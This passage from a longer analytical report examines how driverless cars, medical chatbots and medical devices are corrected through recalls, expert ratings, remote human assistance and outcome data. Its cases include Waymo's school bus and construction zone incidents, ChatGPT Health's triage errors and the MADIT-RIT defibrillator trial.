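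Later in November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where someone is directing traffic by hand. The second followed a collision involving an officer directing traffic. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reported that the company had already sent out an update for hand signals but was still working on a fix for closed lanes. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Andrew Hawkins of the Verge thought the company had already updated its 3,000 cars for the freeway problems, but Engadget's account is more specific and draws on Waymo's own statement.

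### One pair of duties at a time

In both the school bus and construction zone recalls, Waymo's engineers found that the cars could put one reasonable aim above another in the wrong circumstances, and they changed the order of those two. A car with 20 such aims has 190 pairs that could conflict. A complete ranking would settle them all, but a repair after an incident settles only the pair that caused it, and perhaps a few others that follow from it.

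One argument for correcting software after an incident is that each fix reaches the whole fleet. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks in November 2025, faster than any campaign to educate human drivers could work. But shared software also spreads mistakes across the fleet. Seven cars entered construction lanes in the Bay Area on one day, and a new prediction method made cars in several cities misread school buses.

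A fleet can also become safer overall while particular mistakes recur. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The two faults for which Waymo recalled its cars, passing school buses and entering construction zones, would not have been visible in the crash rate because none of those incidents had led to a collision.

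California's ban sets a more demanding test than either recall did. After the school bus fix and again in June, Waymo decided for itself when its correction was good enough. Under the ban, before its cars can return, Waymo has to give the state evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The ability to handle those other situations is the hardest to prove, and it is the part that concerns new situations. The department would learn little from a repeat of the Burlingame closure and more from closures with cones, signs and lane layouts that Waymo's engineers had not seen in advance.

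### Clinicians' ratings of replies to suicidal users

Developers correct medical chat assistants largely through ratings, and those corrections have to hold in conversations that no clinician has read. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over the chatbot's conversations with their son. That October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI described how it had changed the model's replies to people in distress.

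More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal replies, rating the safety of replies from different models, and advising on guides describing what good and bad replies contain. OpenAI used the guides to train and evaluate the model. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, clinicians who reviewed 630 replies found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. In an automated test on more than 1,000 such conversations, 91% of the updated model's replies met OpenAI's standard, compared with 77% for the previous version of GPT-5.

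The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of their ratings. That is lower than it sounds, because raters often agree by chance when most replies are acceptable. Two clinicians who each approved 80% of replies at random would still agree on 68% of them, by the same arithmetic as for the repeated kidney choices.

Disagreement of this size does not explain the improvement. If the clinicians did not know which model had written each reply, random differences between them would make a difference between the models harder to detect. But the disagreement limits what further correction can achieve. Where a quarter of clinicians would reject the reply that the others prefer, OpenAI has to choose whom to follow, and a higher score may only mean that the model has learned what the majority prefers.

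The ratings also don't measure whether fewer people came to harm. OpenAI wrote both the standard and the automated test. The 91% result is therefore evidence only that the correction holds in the kinds of new conversations its staff and clinicians thought to include, and outsiders have since tried other kinds.

### ChatGPT Health and the less typical emergency

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space in ChatGPT for medical questions. By then, more than 260 physicians had given over 600,000 pieces of feedback on the company's health answers, an amount of expert correction that few systems have had before release.

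Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it soon afterwards. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, they used 60 written cases from 21 areas of medicine. They made 16 versions of each case by varying details such as the patient's race and sex, and whether a relative played down the symptoms. They compared the urgency ChatGPT Health recommended in its 960 replies with doctors' judgements.

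The model recognized textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but across all the emergencies it recommended too little urgency 52% of the time. It told patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes, or whose breathing was about to fail, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. One possible explanation is that expert feedback taught the model the standard signs of an emergency better than the reasons those signs matter. The test could not establish this because the researchers did not know which cases OpenAI's physicians had reviewed.

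In borderline cases, the model was also more likely to change its recommendation, usually towards less urgent care, if a friend or relative in the story played down the symptoms. The odds of a change were 11.7 times as high. A 5% chance of a change, for example, would become about 38%, though the estimate is imprecise and the figure could be anywhere from 16% to 66%. Doctors know that families play down symptoms, and a doctor who was swayed this easily would need retraining.

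OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and said that it continually updates the model. The point about typical use has some force, because a real user can answer follow-up questions, and a breathless patient might mention something decisive in the second message. But a frightened person may stop at the first answer if it is reassuring.

The results on suicide are the most relevant to OpenAI's earlier correction. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show people at risk a message directing them to a crisis line. In the test, the message appeared more often when patients had no specific method in mind than when they did, although clinicians treat a specific plan as a sign of greater danger.

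This does not prove that the October correction failed. That correction changed the wording of replies, and the crisis message may depend on a separate mechanism. The researchers also did not run the same cases on an earlier version, so they may have been the first to notice an existing fault. Of the three explanations for a recurrence, closer watching and a different cause fit this case better than a fix that stopped working.

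In one case Ramaswamy described to the Guardian, a patient reported suicidal thoughts and the crisis message appeared every time. When the researchers added normal laboratory results and left the patient's words unchanged, the message appeared in none of 16 attempts. Those results don't indicate whether someone is suicidal, so OpenAI could have found this fault before release by adding one irrelevant fact to a case the system handled correctly.

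## Does a person who can step in at the moment improve the decision?

A correction after an incident comes too late for the people involved, but a person who steps in before the decision is final might help them. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin requested help from such a person, who gave the wrong answer.

The NTSB has reconstructed the event from video. At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo, coming the other way with nobody aboard, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went past. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still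 out. The car behind it followed, and there was no crash.

The NTSB has not published what the assistant could see or how long the answer took. A strobing light can look dark in a single frame, so an assistant who saw a still image had less information than one who saw video. Four cars had also driven past by then, which could have made it look as if the bus's signals were off. The board had issued no final report by early December 2026. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, it had expected the investigation to take 12 to 14 months, which would mean finishing in early 2027.

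### How far should a car trust the answer?

Waymo says its cars can reject an assistant's advice. This one accepted it, although it had already stopped for the bus by itself.

Invented numbers can illustrate the stakes of that choice. Suppose a car estimates a 90% chance that a bus's signals are active, and assistants answer the question correctly 99 times in 100. In 1,000 such encounters, the signals are active in 900, and assistants wrongly answer "No" in 9 of them. The signals are off in the other 100, and assistants correctly answer "No" in 99. The car receives 108 "No" answers, and 9 of them, or one in twelve, would send it past a bus that is loading children. If the car had initially estimated a 99% chance, half of the "No" answers would be wrong.

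So even a very accurate assistant should not always be able to release a car that has stopped for a school bus. A wrong "No" could kill a child, while the passenger loses only a minute if the assistant wrongly answers "Yes". A developer could let a single "Yes" hold the car but require two assistants to answer "No" before it moves. If their mistakes were independent, adding the second assistant would cut the share of wrong releases from one in twelve to about one in 1,100. But two people looking at the same poor image would probably make the same mistake, so a better image might help more than a second person.

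### Seventy people for three thousand cars

Waymo described its assistants' job in a letter to Senator Edward Markey (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The assistants answer questions sent by the cars rather than watching them. A car sends a question when it encounters something ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed, and the software assigns the question to a free assistant certified for that kind of request. The tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Answers take seconds on average, and the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before an answer arrives, so the assistants' answers matter mostly in the cases that are hardest for the car.

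According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Half were in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Only the American staff handle collisions and speak to the police. Waymo retrains assistants every six months and withdraws their certification at once if they make a mistake. It measures them on correctness and handling time, which conflict when the right response is to look at a flashing light for a few seconds longer.

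One assistant is enough for 43 cars if the cars run into trouble at different times. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco stranded more than a thousand cars at once. If a thousand cars had each needed 30 seconds of attention, 70 assistants with no other work would have taken about seven minutes to reach the last one. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* reported that most of the cars moved after a few minutes, but 60 had to wait for someone to come and move them by hand.

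Markey's own office ran the inquiry, though news outlets called it a Senate investigation. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven companies questioned refused to disclose how often people step in. Waymo replied that the figure was a trade secret and was not material to how well its system performs. But the figure is material to how well the assistants perform. Without knowing how many questions they answer and how often they are right, nobody outside the companies can tell whether mistakes like the one in Austin are rare or happen every week.

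The inquiry also criticized Waymo, the only one of the seven with staff overseas, for letting those staff work with Philippine driving licences and over slower connections. The median delay each way is 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 from within the United States. These concerns are reasonable for a moving car but have little bearing on Austin, where the assistant was in Michigan and the car was standing still, so an extra tenth of a second would have made no difference.

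Tesla gives its remote staff more power than Waymo does, letting them drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Waymo's American staff can use a tool to prompt a stopped car forward at 2 miles an hour to get it off a fast road, but the company said in February that it had never used the tool outside training. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey had asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote operations and said he was working on legislation.

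### When the person is a police officer

The people who need to step in at an emergency scene are right by the car and often know things it can't detect, such as where an ambulance will have to turn. An officer responding to a mass shooting in Austin had to break off to move a stalled Waymo, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. In June, another officer moved one blocking the way to a gas explosion at an apartment building. TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* reports at least six cases up to March in which responders had to take control of a Waymo.

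Officials from San Francisco and Austin told NHTSA in a private meeting that it could take up to three minutes to reach someone at Waymo through the car. One caller in San Francisco waited 53 minutes on the company's emergency line. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, said at the meeting that her city was seeing "backsliding of some things that had been improved upon".

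On July 8 NHTSA (2026) wrote to every developer of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and fire. The agency said the incidents could not be excused as rare "edge cases". It called developers to meetings by the end of the month but set no penalty. It has also started drafting its first major safety guidance for driverless cars since 2017 and its first performance standards for them, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*.

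California has gone further. Since July 1, 2026, companies must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, whether the officials telephone or speak through the car, according to the state vehicle code reproduced by FindLaw. The person who answers must be able to immobilize the car, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs. Officials can also order a whole fleet to leave or avoid an area, and the company must pass the order on within two minutes. A car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in that time, so the order will keep later cars away from a fire but not those already nearby. State rules issued in April add licensing and training requirements for remote assistants, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

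The Californian law is hard to reconcile with Waymo's principle that people give advice and the car decides, because the law calls for the car to follow a person's instructions at an emergency scene. This seems right to me as a default, since a firefighter can see the fire and a car that delays following instructions gets in the way. But the car still has to avoid running anyone over while it follows them.

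Obeying a person can also be difficult for a machine. On May 8, 2026, an officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo to stop, and it stopped at the line, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. The officer was then briefly hidden from view, and a collision followed. Human drivers know that an order to stop still holds when they briefly lose sight of the officer. The fix, part of Waymo's November recalls, took six months to reach the cars, based on the dates in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

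### Why supervisors stop watching

A supervisor has a harder job than a remote assistant, who answers when asked, because the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking automation bias. In one form of it, people follow bad advice, and in the other, they miss problems that the machine doesn't point out.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured the second form in 1999 with students on a simulated flying task. All the students had accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event that the gauges showed, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid.

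Long, uneventful supervision adds to the problem. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick around a dial and report the occasional double jump. They missed roughly 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the second. A supervisor of a reliable machine also learns that looking away has no consequences. If a car needs rescuing once in 10,000 kilometres and its supervisor covers 200 kilometres a shift, emergencies will be 50 shifts apart on average. Li Auto's customers once had to take over often enough to stay awake, but drivers have less reason to pay attention as the car improves and takeovers become rarer.

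The best-known case is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night when an Uber test car hit her at 39 miles an hour. The NTSB's investigation, completed in 2019, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and did not predict that she would cross its path. It detected the danger of a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second before braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to give the safety driver a chance to take over, but the alert to the driver sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

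The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down at a phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least brake. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and also blamed Uber for doing too little to prevent distraction, which it should have expected. The company had cut the crew from two people to one the year before and seldom checked the recordings of its drivers.

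The operator of Uber's car was expected to step in during the last second before the crash, but had been relying on the software to drive. Counting the operator and the software as two separate safeguards would have overstated the protection they provided.

### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

Emergency dispatchers are in a better position than safety drivers because they are already talking to the caller, so a machine doesn't have to regain their attention. In a randomized trial in Copenhagen, published in 2021, Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues tested whether a machine could help them. A program monitored 169,049 emergency calls over 16 months and flagged 5,242 as possible cardiac arrests. It alerted dispatchers to about half of the flagged calls, chosen at random.

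| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged calls | 2,581 | 2,661 |
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognized | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Arrests the dispatcher missed | 22 | 32 |

The difference of 2.6 percentage points could easily be chance. By my calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from about two points worse to seven points better. Yet the program alone caught 85.0% of arrests, against 77.5% for dispatchers working without it.

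The alerts had little room to help because the program tended to flag arrests that dispatchers also found, and dispatchers recognized nine in ten of these unaided. False alarms also help explain the result. Only about one alert in eight was a real arrest, so a dispatcher who doubted an alert was usually right. If the 2.6-point difference was real, it would amount to about eight more arrests recognized, alongside 2,263 false alarms. The 22 arrests missed with the alert on the screen show the opposite of automation bias, since dispatchers who had learned that alerts were often false ignored correct ones.

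### Nurses with a triage tool

A more recent study of emergency triage, by R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues, had a better result. It evaluated the introduction of an AI tool that helps nurses decide how urgent each patient is. With the tool, nurses more accurately identified the patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster, according to Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*.

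Xi rates the evidence as good, one level below the top. An evaluation of a rollout is more likely to be misleading than a trial like Copenhagen's, because a hospital that brings in a new tool may also train its staff or pay closer attention to triage, and either could improve the results.

Still, a tool may well help more in triage than in dispatch, because triage relies on subjective criteria and the errors can be large, as they were for children with behavioural symptoms. A nurse also has a few minutes with the patient in the room, so when the tool disagrees, the nurse can look again or ask another question, whereas a dispatcher has seconds and can only listen to a panicking caller.

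### Teams that do worse than their better member

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments, with 370 separate results, that each compared people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The teams usually did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. These losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision.

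Whether people improved an AI's decisions depended most on which of them was more accurate alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they were right 90% of the time. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they were right 69% of the time, less than the AI alone. The bird experts could tell when to trust the AI, but the people reading reviews couldn't, and they overruled it when it was right.

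A better machine can make a worse team. Suppose, for example, that a person catches half of a machine's mistakes but also overturns 5% of its correct decisions.

| Machine's error rate alone | Mistakes the person fixes, per 1,000 | Mistakes the person adds, per 1,000 | Team's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 40 | 14% |
| 10% | 50 | 45 | 9.5% |
| 2% | 10 | 49 | 5.9% |

The person is equally skilled in every row. They help a great deal when the machine gets 20% of decisions wrong, but nearly triple the number of mistakes when it gets only 2% wrong. To improve on the best machine, they would have to overturn no more than about one in 100 of its correct decisions.

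The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI systems have improved enormously since. I know of no later analysis on the same scale that overturns the finding. A 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues fits it: doctors scored 76% on written diagnostic cases with a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone did better than either group. If the pattern holds, more decisions will now fall in the bottom row because machines are stronger. However, the experiments mostly gave the person and the machine the same information, and much of the case for live human help depends on people having information that the machine lacks.

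### When live help is worth having

In the most dramatic cases, there is too little time for a person to step in. Waymo says its remote assistance is not designed for avoiding collisions, and a remote worker in Michigan could not have braked in time for Herzberg. People are more useful once the car has stopped. *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (Land Line, 2026) reported that remote staff called 911 and directed the car to the kerb after a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

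I would most want a person to have a veto after a collision, before the car moves again. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that a car which detects a collision is designed to pull over whether or not the company's staff confirm it. A Cruise taxi was pulling over after a collision when it dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Waymo may well have other checks for someone under the car, but a stationary car can usually wait a few seconds for somebody to look.

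Having time to step in is not enough if the person has only the machine's information. The assistant in Michigan had time, because the Waymo was stationary and the bus was still loading. But as far as anyone has disclosed, they were interpreting the car's view of the street from a thousand miles away, and the car's software had already interpreted it correctly. Asking a person in that position mainly adds another chance of error, and it makes human control seem more meaningful than it is.

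The bus driver, by contrast, knew whether the lights were on. A product called Safety Cloud, which School Bus Fleet covered in October, already lets school buses send warnings to approaching drivers. A driverless car that received such a warning would have a reliable answer from the bus driver, without anyone having to judge a picture.

In nearly all of these cases the person supplies a fact but doesn't change how the machine ranks harms. The Waymo in Austin already gave children boarding a bus priority over its own progress, and a correct "Yes" would have kept it waiting without changing that priority. The clearest exceptions are people with the authority to change the priorities on the spot, such as a police officer who waves a car through a red light, or the technical supervisor in Germany who can approve crossing a solid line. They can improve a moral decision if the car interprets their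 instructions correctly and they have had time to look at the situation.

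## Do outcomes improve, and does that show better moral judgement?

People who rate a machine, repair it after an incident or supervise it live can only correct mistakes they recognize, but counts of deaths and injuries can reveal mistakes that everyone missed at the time. There is now enough of this data from driverless taxis and hospitals to test whether fewer people get hurt. It is harder to test whether a machine that hurts fewer people is also better at judging which harms are worse.

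### Waymo's record over 271 million miles

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates are per million miles, and the last column shows how many more crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
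|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |

The 95% figure compares about three Waymo crashes with the 58 that human drivers would have had. Injury crashes were down 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists, and 82% for motorcyclists. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles to compare them.

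Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. It calculates the human crash rate by dividing the crashes police recorded in the same counties by the miles people drove there, giving more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward because drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes. The comparison leaves out freeways, so it doesn't cover the driving that led California to ban Waymo from them.

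Waymo's own researchers developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed papers such as Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. They leave out crashes in which nothing touched Waymo's car, because police records don't list untouched vehicles either. This rule makes the comparison fair, but it has moral consequences, because if a Waymo taxi brakes oddly and two other cars collide behind it, the injuries are missing from Waymo's total. Keeling's motorcyclist case raised the same problem.

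### What outside researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall, 76% lower in Phoenix and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, based on two crashes.

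Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%, but the two analyses used very different human benchmarks. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 3.77 after adding unreported crashes and giving more weight to busy districts. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is 55% below the lower benchmark, but this comparison understates the reduction because Waymo's rate includes minor injuries that most drivers would never report. It is hard to doubt that Waymo's cars are in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, although the size of the reduction depends a good deal on the benchmark.

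The IIHS check was not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and the companies write the crash descriptions themselves. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with those descriptions. Jang had a language model read them for all companies and identify which vehicle had hit the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these correctly. It had followed the companies' framing, even though Jang had instructed it to use only the points of contact.

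Empty cars further complicate the comparison because nobody inside them can be hurt. Jang found that about half of the driverless cars in crashes were empty. Automated cars' crashes were less likely to injure someone than human drivers' crashes, but the gap shrank by about 42% when Jang counted only occupied cars. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. Empty cars may therefore exaggerate the fall in injuries, but they cannot explain the fall in crashes violent enough to set off an airbag.

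### Has the rate fallen over time?

Waymo's injury rate has not clearly fallen. Waymo (2023) reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles up to October 2023, compared with 0.67 today. But the earlier figure came from only about three crashes, and the company has since expanded in cities with different risks. Its advantage over human drivers has hardly changed. It had 85% fewer injury crashes than they did in 2023, and 82% fewer in the updates to December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026. The reduction in serious injuries rose from 92% to 94% and then 95% over those three updates, according to Waymo and its *From the road* (2026), but a single crash would change these figures noticeably.

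Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. These rates are based on only 16 crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The fall that the Los Angeles Times found in federal data may be partly due to a rule change in June 2025, after which companies no longer had to report the most trivial incidents.

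A bad software update would also be slow to show up in Waymo's cumulative figures. Suppose the cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles until March 2026, and an update then doubled the rate. By the end of June the cumulative rate would be about 0.80, and the reduction shown on Waymo's site would fall from 82% to 79%. Waymo says it pools software versions because dividing the miles would make the statistics weaker. That is true, but pooling also makes it harder to tell whether each round of correction has made the cars safer. The public figures are much better evidence that the cars have been safer than human drivers for years.

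Much of Waymo's safety advantage probably has little to do with how its software ranks harms. Eliminating drunk driving, speeding and phone use prevents many crashes, whatever relative value the software places on passengers and pedestrians. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. In most of the rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, another vehicle had hit the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reviewed 45 serious crashes, and the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off.

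### The child in Santa Monica

Waymo judges a single decision by comparing the car with a simulated human driver. On the morning of January 23, 2026, a Waymo had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica and turned, empty, into a side street. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the street from behind a large SUV. The Waymo, travelling at 17 miles an hour, braked but hit her, causing minor injuries.

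According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 miles an hour before it hit her. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour. An impact at that speed has more than five times the energy of one at 6, so the difference could matter a great deal to a child. Waymo called the lower impact speed "a demonstration of the material safety benefit" of its system.

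Waymo's established model of this kind is called NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Engineers base its response times on those of real drivers who were watching the road. They can make the test harder or easier to pass by making the simulated driver respond faster or slower. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo gives the simulated driver quicker responses in tests with pedestrians and cyclists than in tests with other vehicles, which makes the test stricter where the people at risk have the least protection.

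Critics object that the comparison starts too late. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, argues that a careful driver would have slowed down before any child appeared, because a child running out from between cars is an ordinary event outside a school in the morning. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, wanted Waymo to release the video so people could see what the girl was doing before she emerged.

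Waymo's figures allow a rough test of Koopman's argument. A car braking at a constant rate needs a distance proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 miles an hour takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 takes 15² = 225. The speed limit had been 15 until about 40 feet before the crash site, where it rose to 25. If the Waymo had still been travelling at 15, it would have stopped just short of the girl.

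The simulated human slows only from 17 miles an hour to 14, so the brakes act over 93 units of distance. Stopping from 9 takes 81. A driver with ordinary reflexes passing the school at 9 would have stopped in time, although the Waymo, with its faster reactions, did not. This calculation assumes that the girl would have been in the same place when a slower car reached her, which nobody can know. It also doesn't establish whether 17 was unreasonable, since the limit was 25. But it shows that the speed chosen beforehand mattered as much as the reaction, and Waymo's comparison assumed the human driver was going as fast as the car.

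NHTSA is investigating that earlier choice. According to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the question is whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the time of day and the children nearby. A crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were also nearby. Reuters mentioned the investigation in November without reporting an outcome. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that federal records show one earlier case of a Waymo making contact with a child, so there are too few cases to answer the question from crash counts soon.

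### A simulated driver who anticipates danger

In June Waymo (2026) introduced a new reference driver, called ReD, that can also model how a competent person anticipates risk. The simulated driver predicts several ways the next few seconds could go, and replans when events differ too much from its predictions. This partly answers Koopman, because engineers could use ReD to estimate how fast a competent driver would have approached the queue of cars.

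The published tests do not yet cover that question. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025), Schumann, Engström and colleagues, of Waymo and Delft University of Technology, compared an active inference model with real drivers in three situations, none involving a pedestrian: a car ahead braking, an oncoming car crossing the centre line, and a car failing to give way at a junction. They adjusted the model to fit the first two and then found that it also worked in the third.

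The new model also has a ranking of harms built into it. Its simulated driver chooses the plan that best balances keeping up speed, avoiding harsh braking, staying in lane and avoiding collisions. If researchers give more weight to keeping up speed, the simulated driver will go past a school faster, and its record will be easier for a real car to match. Even if the model matches drivers' typical behaviour, someone still has to decide how careful a driver ought to be before using it as a standard.

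### How long a defibrillator should wait

An implanted defibrillator paces or shocks the heart once it has beaten faster than a set rate for longer than a set time. But a heart can also race for less dangerous reasons, such as exercise or a disturbance in its upper chambers.

For years, many doctors set the devices to act almost immediately because they reasonably assumed that delay could kill. In 2012 Arthur Moss and colleagues published MADIT-RIT, a trial that tested this assumption by randomly assigning 1,500 patients who had a device as a precaution to one of three settings.

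| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 beats a minute | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Do not treat | Treat after 60 seconds |
| 200–249 beats a minute | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds |
| 250 beats a minute or more | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Patients given needless treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
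| Deaths | 34 (6.6%) | 16 (3.2%) | 21 (4.3%) |

Over an average of 1.4 years, the high-rate and delayed settings both cut needless treatment by more than three quarters. The high-rate setting also cut the risk of death by 55%, though with so few deaths the true reduction could have been anywhere from 15% to 76%. Deaths also fell with the delayed setting, but the drop was just short of statistical significance.

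With conventional settings, 22% of patients received treatment that doctors considered correct, because the rhythm really did come from the heart's lower chambers, where the dangerous rhythms start. The figure was 9% with the high-rate setting and 6% with the delayed setting. Since patients on these slower settings did not die more often, many of the rhythms must have stopped by themselves. A panel of specialists reviewing each recording would have approved the treatments, because the device had identified the rhythm correctly. Their ratings would have supported the conventional settings, and only comparing patients' outcomes showed that those settings treated patients too soon.

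Researchers are less certain why fewer patients died. Most of the treatments the new settings avoided were bursts of pacing, not shocks, and pacing can occasionally make a heart rhythm worse. In ADVANCE III, a trial of 1,902 patients published in 2013, Maurizio Gasparini and colleagues found that waiting for more fast beats before treating cut treatments by 37% but made no clear difference to deaths. There is therefore strong evidence that waiting reduces needless treatment, but weaker evidence that it improves survival.

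The 2015 recommendations followed these trials. They advise a longer wait and, in patients who have the device as a precaution, treating only rhythms faster than a threshold between 185 and 200 beats a minute. These recommendations later needed revising too. Thøgersen and colleagues described patients whose devices failed to treat a life-threatening rhythm, and warned that settings tested on one manufacturer's device may work differently on another's. The 2019 update by Stiles and colleagues gives separate advice for each manufacturer's devices.

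### Why the trial could correct the rule

This is the clearest case of people using observed results to improve a machine's life-and-death rule, and it depended on conditions that driverless cars mostly lack. Moss and colleagues could change two numbers without altering the rest of the device. They kept the settings fixed long enough to learn from them, and assigned patients at random so that sicker patients were not concentrated in one group. A company that retrains a driving network changes thousands of behaviours at once and usually releases the new version to everybody.

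Needless treatment was also common. One in five patients on conventional settings received it during the trial, so a few hundred patients in each group were enough to show a large difference. Unavoidable collisions in which a car could hit one person or another are too rare for a comparable trial to finish.

Each patient bore both the risk of waiting and the risk of a needless shock, so doctors did not have to decide whether one person should suffer for another's benefit. They already agreed on wanting patients to live longer with fewer needless shocks. The trial corrected their belief about how to achieve this, and the devices' behaviour improved without anyone changing their values.

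### Automatic alerts in 11 hospitals

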